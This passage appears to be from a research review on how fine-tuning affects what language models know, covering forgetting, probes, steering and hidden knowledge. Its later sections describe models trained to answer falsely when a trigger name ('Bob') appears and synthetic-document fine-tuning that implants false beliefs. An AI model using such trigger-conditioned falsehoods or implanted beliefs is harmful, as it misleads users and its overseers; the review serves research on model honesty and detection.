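| Output entropy and variation between layers | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The hidden-state probe worked well on other questions in the same format but poorly on new formats. The probe that combined output entropy with a simple measure of how much the hidden state varies between layers did worse on the original format, but its performance barely dropped on new ones. The hidden-state probe had thousands of dimensions to draw on, so it probably learned features of the format along with features of correctness.

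Other work finds similar limits. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) could only partly confirm earlier claims that hidden states encode truthfulness, and found that generalising to text written by the models themselves remained difficult. *DECK* (2026) trained probes for correct answers on TriviaQA at four layers of Llama 3 8B. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74 on held-out TriviaQA questions. On SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions, they failed at two layers and worked weakly at the other two. A signal for wrong answers is thus not interchangeable with a signal for unanswerable questions, which Shi and colleagues' probes detected after HotpotQA training.

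These results also affect how to interpret a probe trained on a starting model and then applied to its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning on short answers changes the answer format, which alone can reduce a hidden-state probe's performance to near chance. If the old probe fails, an experimenter should first try it on the starting model with a prompt that produces equally short answers. If it fails there too, the format is enough to explain the failure, and fine-tuning need not have changed which facts the model represents internally as known.

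## Whether the stored facts themselves are damaged

A fine-tuned model may also answer wrongly because training has damaged a fact it used to have. Kaplan and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts and found that names resembling real places harmed old knowledge far more than random identifiers did. A general habit of guessing would not easily explain this difference. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) recovered part of the lost accuracy by shifting the hidden states of fine-tuned models along a single direction. This suggests that at least some of the forgotten facts are still stored, but the model fails to retrieve them.

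### Old facts are lost as new ones are learned

Kaplan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training data contained 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts of four types, such as the capital of a country or the language of a book. The test questions covered other facts, which the model had recalled correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning.

Accuracy on these test questions reached 93% in the first one or two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell as the model learned the unknown facts, and leveled off at 78% once the model had learned them. A model trained only on the known facts stayed at about 96%.

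The researchers then trained some of the weights and froze the rest. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Earlier work links feed-forward blocks to the storage of facts.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
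| Feed-forward blocks | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Input matrices of the feed-forward blocks | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Output matrix of the feed-forward blocks | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention blocks | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with only known facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Generally, the more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost. Training only the attention blocks protected old facts because it kept the model from learning new ones, so it suits developers who want to teach only a format. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about how much of the attention block is safe to train. The results above show that training the whole block is safe, but according to another passage, training is safe only when limited to a single matrix within it.

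The attention-only model also bears on the guessing conjecture. It was trained for many epochs on answers to 8,000 questions it could not answer, and it memorised almost none of them. Blind guessing, in Kang and colleagues' sense, was therefore nearly the only way it could lower its loss on those questions. The study did not test whether the model learned to guess, but if it did, guessing did little damage to the facts it had already stored.

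Forgetting was much milder with ordinary data. After five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, accuracy on known facts was 79.5%, which is 7.4 points below the highest value in any run but only 2.6 points (six of 229 questions) below the starting model. Losses this small could not explain why a model stops declining questions altogether.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

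To find out why learning new facts harms old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They always asked the model which country a place was in, and it learned every new fact in both conditions.

The three explanations predict different results. If the cause is a habit of answering without knowledge, the harm should be similar with both kinds of name. If it is a shortage of room, the harm should depend on the number of new facts. If it is interference between similar representations, the harm should be large only with name-like places.

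With a million new facts, accuracy on known places fell by 39 percentage points when the new places had name-like names and by 0 to 4 points when they had identifiers. The drop was about the same when the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with invented or random ones, at 38 to 41 points for name-like names and 4 for identifiers.

They also built two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. The table shows how similar each kind was to real cities inside the model before fine-tuning, and how much the model forgot after learning 10,000 facts. Similarity is the average cosine between final-layer hidden states. The probe column gives the average probability that a linear probe assigned to the name being a city.

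| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | City probe | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rises steadily with similarity. This is good evidence against a simple limit on capacity, since the number of facts was the same in every row. The cause could still be either similar representations or shared spelling, because each replaced token also removed a piece of a real place name.

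The researchers also measured how far the hidden states of known places moved during training. They took the state $h$ at the last token of the name in a middle layer and computed

$$\text{drift}=\mathbb E\big[1-\cos(h_{\text{before}},h_{\text{after}})\big]$$

Drift rose to about 5% in both conditions during the first epoch, presumably as the model learned the format. It stayed there with identifiers but rose further, to about 11%, with name-like places. A drift of 11% is an angle of about 27 degrees between the old and new states, which could be enough to weaken a transferred probe.

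### How learning about Bergadena changes an answer about Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Every subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents its name, and every answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix with one term for each stored fact, and it gives each possible answer a score:

$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top,\qquad s_y(x)=u_y^\top W k_x$$

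Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model returns the answer with the highest score, which for Milan is Italy.

Now suppose that training teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. With learning rate $\eta$, one step adds $\eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top$ to the matrix, where $\bar u$ is the average of the output vectors weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The score of country $y$ for Milan therefore changes by

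$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan})=\eta\,\big\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\big\rangle\,\big\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\;k_{\text{Milan}}\big\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the model can learn about Bergadena without affecting Milan.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, $\eta=0.1$, and the model gives Greece and Italy a probability of 0.05 each for Bergadena. With an overlap of 0.7, one step raises Greece's score for Milan by $0.1\times0.95\times0.7\approx0.067$ and lowers Italy's by about 0.004, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.07. If the lead began at 0.2, the model would place Milan in Greece after three such steps. With an overlap of 0.1, it would take about twenty.

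Thousands of new facts push Milan towards many different countries, and much of this cancels out. What remains behaves like random noise, and its size grows with the square root of

$$S=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\langle k_j,k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle^2$$

where $M$ is the number of new facts. The model forgets Milan's country when the noise exceeds Italy's lead. Facts with a small lead should therefore suffer most. In the experiments on real facts, accuracy fell by about 13 points from its starting level on questions the starting model had always answered correctly, and by about 21 points on questions it had answered correctly with only some prompts.

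But the formula fails when applied directly to the similarities in the table. For a million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45, $S$ is at least $10^6\times0.45^2\approx200{,}000$. For 10,000 name-like places, $S$ cannot exceed 10,000, even if every overlap were 1. By the formula, the identifiers should do far more damage, but they cause a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places.

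A likely reason is that hidden states in the same layer share a large component, which raises the cosine between any two names. The experiment spread its new facts almost evenly over the countries, so this shared component would raise all the countries' scores by similar amounts and leave Italy with the highest score. The relevant overlap is therefore what remains after removing the shared component. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account and use it only to predict orderings. The formula also treats the keys as fixed, although the keys moved in their own measurements.

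In this model, training never deletes anything. The term that links Milan to Italy is still in the matrix, but the model answers "Greece" because newer terms outweigh it. Even the best evidence that a fact has been damaged is therefore compatible with the fact still being stored.

### Holding the outputs in place

If the harm comes from competing answers, keeping the model's answer probabilities stable should prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues did this with *self-distillation*. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy of it as a teacher, and continued training on all the facts with the loss

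$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the model for moving away from the teacher's output probabilities. SEAT used a similar penalty on questions with swapped names, but did so to preserve abstention. With self-distillation, the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on known ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

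Methods that restrict changes to the weights worked much less well. Four of them, including LoRA, left accuracy on known facts between 80% and 83% at their best settings, compared with 91% for self-distillation. This fits the formula, because a limit on the size of a weight change applies equally whether or not the change affects Milan.

To test which probabilities matter, the researchers applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position in the experiment with 10,000 name-like places. Forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3. Applying the penalty to 76 random tokens instead had no effect. The likely tokens presumably include most plausible competitors, such as other countries.

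Self-distillation also held the drift of known places to about 5%, the same as with identifiers. The researchers count this as support for interference, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of names, because a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier outputs would also keep it from learning a new habit of answering.

### What this leaves of the behavioural explanation

The comparison of names is strong evidence that a general habit of guessing does not cause the loss of known facts. Both conditions trained the model to answer the same number of questions it had no answer to, with identical wording. A habit that did not depend on the name could explain at most the few points lost in the condition with identifiers.

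However, this argument covers only known questions, and the original conjecture was about unknown ones. A model trained on identifiers could have kept nearly all its old facts and still started guessing confidently about every obscure village, and the experiment would not have detected that change.

A habit of answering could also depend on the kind of name. A model trained to assign a country to strings like Loc_fcfb46ee might not do so for other names, but one trained on names like Bergadena might do so for every unfamiliar town. The city probe results make this more plausible, because the starting model's representations of the name-like places were much closer to those of cities than its representations of the identifiers were. If the habit spread in proportion to similarity, it would affect real places in the same order as the forgetting in the table.

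This version does not yet explain why the habit would override a fact the model knows well, which interference explains more naturally. But the habit could easily account for confident answers to questions whose answers the model doesn't know. One could test this by taking real villages that the starting model cannot place, leaving them out of training, and comparing the model's confidence about them after training on name-like places and after training on identifiers. If confidence rises in both models, the habit is general, and if it rises only in the model trained on name-like places, the habit spreads by similarity.

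### Finding features that change with the training data

Dimakopoulos and colleagues studied forgetting by examining models' internals. For pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, they built seven training sets each, equal in size, with 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% unknown facts from twelve EntityQuestions relations. They trained the models for up to 50 epochs, and accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, as it had in PaLM 2.

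They then broke the middle layer's hidden states into features with sparse autoencoders, the tool Ferrando and colleagues used to find features for known and unknown names. Comparing only two models would turn up many features that differ by chance or for unrelated reasons, so the researchers looked for features whose average activation rose or fell steadily across all seven mixtures.

To select features, the researchers draw a random sample of the questions, with repetition, and average each feature's activation over that sample for every mixture. They use two statistical tests to check for a steady trend, then rank the features that pass by how much they change between the 0% and 100% mixtures. They repeat this 1,000 times and keep only the features that rank in the top 1,000 every time. This leaves between 160 and 713 rising or falling features per model, at most 2.2% of the total.

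A steady trend doesn't show that a feature affects the answers, so they tested each one by *steering*. While the model trained only on unknown facts answered questions, they shifted its hidden states along the feature's direction $d$:

$$h'=h\pm\alpha\,s\,d$$

Here $s$ is the typical length of a hidden state and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. They tried every candidate feature at $\alpha=0.4$, then tuned the strength for the 40 best. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after steering with its most effective feature, alongside the accuracy of a model trained only on known facts.

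| Model | Trained on unknown facts | With steering | Trained on known facts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.238 | 0.333 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.191 | 0.227 | 0.360 | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.157 | 0.219 | 0.319 | 38% |

The shift is the same vector for every question, so it cannot supply the facts that one village is in Canada and another in Greece. If the right answers return, most of that information must still have been in the weights. Across the twelve features examined in detail, the model trained on known facts also gave 72% to 87% of the newly correct answers, which suggests that steering restored old knowledge rather than producing lucky guesses.

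### How far to trust the recovery

The recovery is unlikely to be an accident of choosing the best among many features. Steering with features whose activations did not change across the mixtures mostly lowered accuracy. On new questions, with the steering strengths fixed in advance, the twelve features raised accuracy by an average of 21.2% relative to the unsteered model, compared with 23.0% on the questions used for tuning.

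Steering may instead have made common answers more likely. Questions about the country in which a work was created make up only about 9% of the training pool, but they accounted for 31% of the newly correct answers with Llama's best feature and 57% with another feature. These questions have few plausible answers, so making a frequent one, such as the United States, more likely would correct many errors without any recall. The model trained on known facts would usually get those questions right too, so the 72% to 87% overlap cannot rule this out. Measuring accuracy separately for common and rare countries would help test this explanation.

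The best interventions also worked in an unexpected direction. Llama's most effective feature became weaker as the share of unknown facts rose. If this weakening had caused the forgetting, strengthening the feature should have helped, but the gain came from weakening it further. The intervention also moved the hidden states almost four times as far as the average difference between the models trained on known and on unknown facts. Steering therefore did not return the model to its earlier state. Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that later layers may correct for imprecise changes, and they say that their results do not establish these directions as the mechanism of forgetting.

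They also subtracted the whole average shift between the two models to reverse it directly. Accuracy rose in all three models, and fell when they added the shift instead. This is better evidence that the shift itself does harm, though the gains were mostly smaller than those from single features.

Llama's best feature gave a relative gain of 8% with early stopping and 33% after 50 epochs. So one vector can restore more knowledge as the model forgets more. Most of the gap remained in all three models, and these experiments can't show whether the unrecovered knowledge is erased or needs a different intervention for each fact.

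### Erased or out of reach

Dang and colleagues undid most of the errors by adding known facts late in training, which is further evidence that forgotten facts survive. When the late facts left out one kind, such as people's universities, accuracy on that kind still improved substantially. This suggests that the late facts did more than remind the model of the relevant kind of answer. Mixing the same known facts into the data from the start helped less.

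Dang and colleagues also found that forgetting spreads between questions with similar wording. After a model learned unknown facts through one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that used similar words but asked for something else, and by only 6.7% on questions that asked for the same thing in different words. This seems to conflict with the results for random identifiers, which did little harm even though they appeared in exactly the same question as the real places. The known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' training data may explain the difference, because known examples of the same kind help keep the model's attention on the name. If they protect attention in this way, similarity between names could be the main remaining source of harm.

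*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a controlled study with small training sets of facts, shows most clearly that a model can lose access to facts it still stores. A transformer learned two separate sets of facts in pretraining and then trained only on new ones. In one version of the experiment, its recall of the old facts collapsed, then returned as training on the same new facts continued. Nothing in the data could have retaught the old facts, so they must have survived. The paper's explanation is that training shifted all the old representations together, which hid the facts, and that normalisation inside the network later undid the shift. When the new facts overlapped with both old sets, recall declined slowly and did not return.

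The forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments looks more like the slow kind. The similarities between the hidden states of known places changed by 0.07 on average under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.02 under self-distillation, so the states did not simply shift together. Accuracy also did not recover with more training. These results make some damage to the stored facts more likely, although Kaplan and colleagues allow that part of the loss may be a failure of recall.

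One of their side results shows that fine-tuning can make stored facts harder to retrieve even when it teaches nothing new. On questions the starting model could answer only occasionally, accuracy dropped from about 16% to below 5% after training on well-known facts alone, but only to about 14% when the training included unknown facts. Interference from new facts cannot explain the drop, since it was larger without them. The researchers suggest that training on easy facts makes the model worse at retrieving harder ones.

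### Knowing an answer without producing it

Even models without this kind of fine-tuning have facts they fail to express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ with right answers $A$, wrong answers $B$ and some score $S$ for each answer, the degree of knowledge is

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf 1\big[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\big]$$

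This is much like an AUROC for a single question. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of the answer, or from a linear probe on its hidden states. If the probe ranks the answers better than any output-based score does, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 gave a probability of 0.76 to the wrong answer "BMW", a company that makes an engine called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers were right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The answer's probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. P(True), for which the model is prompted to judge an answer, did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

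Across about 1,700 questions and three chat models, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never generated it in 1,000 tries.

Fine-tuning experiments that label a fact unknown because 170 answers were all wrong will therefore sometimes count hidden knowledge as unknown, and an internal signal that marks such a question as known would be partly right. However, recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. The researchers had to add the missing true answers by hand, and a probe may rank an answer first because it is plausible for the question, even if the model has no memory of the fact.

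Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using a new benchmark. They call missing facts "empty shelves" and inaccessible ones "lost keys". They report that the strongest models encode nearly all the facts tested, and that many errors previously blamed on missing knowledge are failures of recall. Letting a model think before it answers corrects a substantial share of these failures.

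Neither study compares a model before and after fine-tuning, but their methods would suit that comparison. For questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but gets wrong afterwards, one could check whether a probe still ranks the old answer first or whether the model finds it after some reasoning. Recovering the answer either way would show that the fact is still there, but a failure to recover it would be harder to interpret because the fact might survive in a form that neither method reaches.

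Slow relearning does not prove erasure either. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network trained on an artificial grammar stopped using some of the grammar's rules after fine-tuning and later relearned them. It took longer to relearn the simplest rules than a new network took to learn them from scratch, because training first had to undo their suppression.

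Whether a lost fact is erased or out of reach also affects how confident the resulting error will be. Milan is still a familiar name to a model that now places it in Greece, so a signal that responds to familiar names would still mark the question as known and give no warning of the error. A signal based on the gap between the top answer's score and the others would work better at first, since Italy and Greece have nearly equal scores around the point where Greece overtakes Italy. With further training, Greece could pull far ahead, and that warning would disappear too. Kaplan and colleagues and Dimakopoulos and colleagues measured whether answers were right but not how confident the models were, so their results do not show which of these happens. Either experiment could easily be extended to record the probability of each newly wrong answer and compare it with the probabilities of guesses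 about facts the model never had.

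## Two comparison cases: a trained false answer and an implanted belief

Probe results from a fine-tuned model are easier to interpret when compared with results from models whose training had a known aim. In one case, researchers trained models to give wrong answers to questions they could also answer correctly, and probes could still recover the correct answer. In another, researchers trained models on thousands of documents that treat a false statement as true, which is the closest anyone has come to deliberately changing a model's belief.

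Both cases concern whether a model represents a particular statement as true. For a model that confidently places Benedict in Texas, the question is instead whether it still has an internal signal that it lacks the answer.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer truthfully or not depending on a name in the prompt. The training label was correct if the name was Alice and followed a fixed wrong rule if it was Bob. Under the rule for addition problems, a sum counted as correct only if its first digit was one too high, so for 25 + 31 the label marked 66 as correct and 56 as wrong. For questions about who wrote a book, anyone with the right first name counted as the author. They fine-tuned eight starting models on each of twelve datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

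The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and applied them unchanged to prompts with Bob. With Alice, the correct answer and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to track either. With Bob, they differ on some questions. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe tracks the correct answer, and 0 means it tracks the model's output.

Probes in the middle layers mostly matched the truth. Early layers contained little information about the truth or the model's output, and probes in later layers sometimes matched the output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of the best layer's. This method requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

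They summarised the results as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best probe compared the hidden states after each of the two possible answers and recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it had an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap. A plain logistic regression on the last token of the prompt recovered 81% and 68% in the same two tests.

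A probe retrained on correct labels in Bob's prompts did better still, with an AUROC of 0.862 in the final layer, compared with 0.867 in Alice's prompts. So the correct answer was almost as readable in Bob's prompts as in Alice's, even at a depth where a transferred probe could be misleading. This is another reason for caution about the merged final-layer groups in Shen and colleagues' plots.

### Why the quirky models are a favourable case

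The result shows that a model can output a wrong answer while the right one remains readable from its internal activations, but the training made this likely. Training rewarded correct answers on Alice's prompts throughout, so the model had to keep computing them. Fine-tuning on unknown facts has no equivalent of Alice's prompts once the model has memorised the taught facts.

The experiment also compares two prompts in one fine-tuned model, whereas a before-and-after study compares two sets of weights. Most of the quirky models were trained lightly, with LoRA. On the seven starting models that had both kinds of training, the share that plain logistic regression recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 68% with LoRA to 63% with full fine-tuning, and the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69%. Mallen and colleagues warn that even LoRA probably overwrote some of the original circuitry, and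 that the new behaviour did not have to compete with much other knowledge for space.

They also tested whether the models used the probes' directions by reflecting hidden states along each one. Reflecting along the difference between the average "true" and "false" states affected the output much more than reflecting along the logistic regression's direction. A probe can therefore be accurate even when its direction has little influence on what the model writes.

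### Documents about a hot oven

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF). For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact is true. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. They mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mix, one fact at a time. For comparison, they tried a persuasive system prompt and a method that edits the weights directly.

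The facts ranged from absurd claims (gravity follows an inverse cube law) to subtle technical errors (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane) and invented versions of events from before and after the model's training cutoff.

The tests of generality measured whether the model used the false fact when it wasn't asked about it directly. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on documents and prompted models generally used the false temperature in these tasks, while directly edited models mostly did not. Absurd facts were the main exception.

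When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied but kept their number at 40,000, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the fact much more in indirect tasks. A typical fine-tuning set for unknown facts has only one question and answer per fact, so a model trained on it may be able to recite the taught facts without using them in other tasks.

Document training doesn't always generalise so well. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on them changed the model's sentiment on closely related questions but not its behaviour in later tasks. Those subjects involve attitudes as well as facts, which may explain part of the difference.

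### Challenging the answer

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept affirming it unless it was absurd. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made a negligible difference in Qwen3-32B, which rarely switched between affirming and rejecting the fact partway through.

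The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether a model "believes" something in the operational sense can therefore depend on which test is used.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on chats whose system prompt described the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer asserted them. Labelling the documents as false, with no instruction to pretend, weakened the model's belief only in the absurd facts. The same false content can thus produce either an answer tied to one context, as with Bob in the quirky models, or a lasting change, depending on what the model is trained to do with it.

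### Truth probes on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe. They trained the standard one to separate true from false statements of general knowledge in the edited model, then applied it to the implanted fact and the true fact it replaced. They counted the implant as successful if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Document training succeeded on most facts that weren't absurd.

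But prompting succeeded on standard truth probes too, although it changes no weights and the prompted models often abandoned the fact under pressure. Such a probe alone therefore can't show that training has changed a belief.

The other probe was stricter. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and used another 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 facts at a time and tested it on the one left out. It picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it.

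For many facts, the general truth direction classified the falsehood as true, while a newly trained probe could distinguish it from true statements. Slocum and colleagues interpret a probe's success as a sign that the model may represent the claim as false without saying so. They also caution that success doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe partly relied on features for hypothetical situations and for how ordinary a text is. Slocum and colleagues describe the facts that the probe missed as linearly indistinguishable from true ones, but a probe's failure to generalise doesn't prove that no separating direction exists.

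*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model trained on such documents could still be playing a role, or could hold the belief only in some contexts. Checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is about as hard as checking whether it holds any other belief.

### A false statement and a missing answer

A truth probe uses a statement, such as "Benedict is in Texas", while a probe for knowing uses only the question. They can give different results because a model that represents no location for Benedict as true may or may not represent that the answer is missing.

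The table shows the expected results in each case if the probes worked perfectly. For the two comparison cases, the last column is an inference, since neither study measured it.

| Case | Model's wrong answer scores as true | Correct answer scores as true | Question scores as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in a prompt with Bob | no | yes | yes |
| Implanted false fact | yes | no | yes |
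| Guess on an untaught unknown question, changed output policy | no more than other plausible answers | no more than other plausible answers | no |
| Guess on an untaught unknown question, changed belief | possibly | no more than other plausible answers | yes |

The quirky models cannot be a direct template for a changed output policy, because with Bob there is a correct answer to recover. The model never knew that Benedict is in Hubbard County, so even a perfectly preserved signal could only mark the answer as missing. A truth probe's failure to find the correct location is therefore not evidence about whether fine-tuning changed a belief.

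An implanted fact also differs from a guess because the training supplied that fact thousands of times. If the internal signal then marks the fact as known, it correctly indicates that the model has something to recall, even though the fact is false. A changed belief about an untaught question would be stranger, because the signal would mark as known an answer that no training had supplied.

### When invented things start to seem real

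Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closer to measuring a signal of knowing. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on documents about one false fact. They then asked about 24 invented things that the models had never seen, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, and 24 real counterparts. The prompt asked whether each was real or fictional and supplied the start of the answer, "It is". From the probabilities of the next word they computed

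$$p(\text{real})=\frac{P(\text{"real"})}{P(\text{"real"})+P(\text{"fictional"})}$$

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before document training | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After training on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

Training on a single false fact made the models much more likely to treat unrelated invented names as real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also found that ordinary document training removes most of the separation between real and made-up things. Models treated made-up things as real 30 to 46 percentage points less often when the first stage of training was done on the pretrained checkpoint instead of the chat model.

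This resembles a changed belief because it affects names outside the training data. But the figures are average output probabilities, which can shift while real names still rank above invented ones. The hidden states might also still distinguish the two as well as they did before.

Whether a place is real is also separate from whether a model has information about it. Benedict is a real place, and a model could correctly represent it as real while representing its location as unknown.

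### Tests that carry over

The transferred probe applies most directly here, and Mallen and colleagues' rule is one way to choose its layer. Shi and colleagues used such a probe after HotpotQA training, but on false premises instead of missing facts.

Sutradhar and Roger made a similar check with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's middle-layer states into words. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the lens's top ten words. The count averaged 0.534 when the starting model read a false fact and 0.006 when a model read the false fact it had been trained on. Fitting new lenses to the fine-tuned models did not change the results, so a mismatch with the old lens does not explain the low counts. A version of this check for missing answers could count words such as "unknown" and "unsure", provided the starting model produces them on unknown questions.

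Challenging an answer needs more adaptation because a model that retracts a guess about Benedict has no true answer to return to, as it would after retracting an implanted fact. It can only guess again or answer "I don't know." The model may also retract correct answers when challenged, so the useful measure is how much more often it retracts answers to untaught unknown questions than to known ones.

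Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that this test and an internal readout can disagree about individual facts. Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model to accept any false fact in its prompt. The model still held to the fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, but the count of falsity words did not predict which facts it held to (correlation 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, in the expected direction.

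Behaviour in new contexts may be the most informative test that needs no access to hidden states. If a fine-tuned model places Benedict in Texas, one could ask it, in separate conversations, who governs the state Benedict is in, or how to drive to Benedict from Chicago. If the answers imply different states, the model has probably learned to fill in a place name without learning a stable location for Benedict. If they all imply Texas, it may have a stable wrong association, although it might have had the same one before fine-tuning. One could also ask the question in a format unlike the training data. If the model then goes back to declining to answer, fine-tuning has taught it a habit tied to the format, much like Bob's wrong answers.

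Some of these tests already cover unknown facts, because Slocum and colleagues included events from after the end of the starting model's training data. On open questions about these events, the starting model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the trained model about 20%. But the documents described these events, so the trained model had something to say. The starting model also often favoured the false version already, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. Asking the same models about recent events that no document mentioned would show whether the trained model had also become readier to answer questions it still could not answer.
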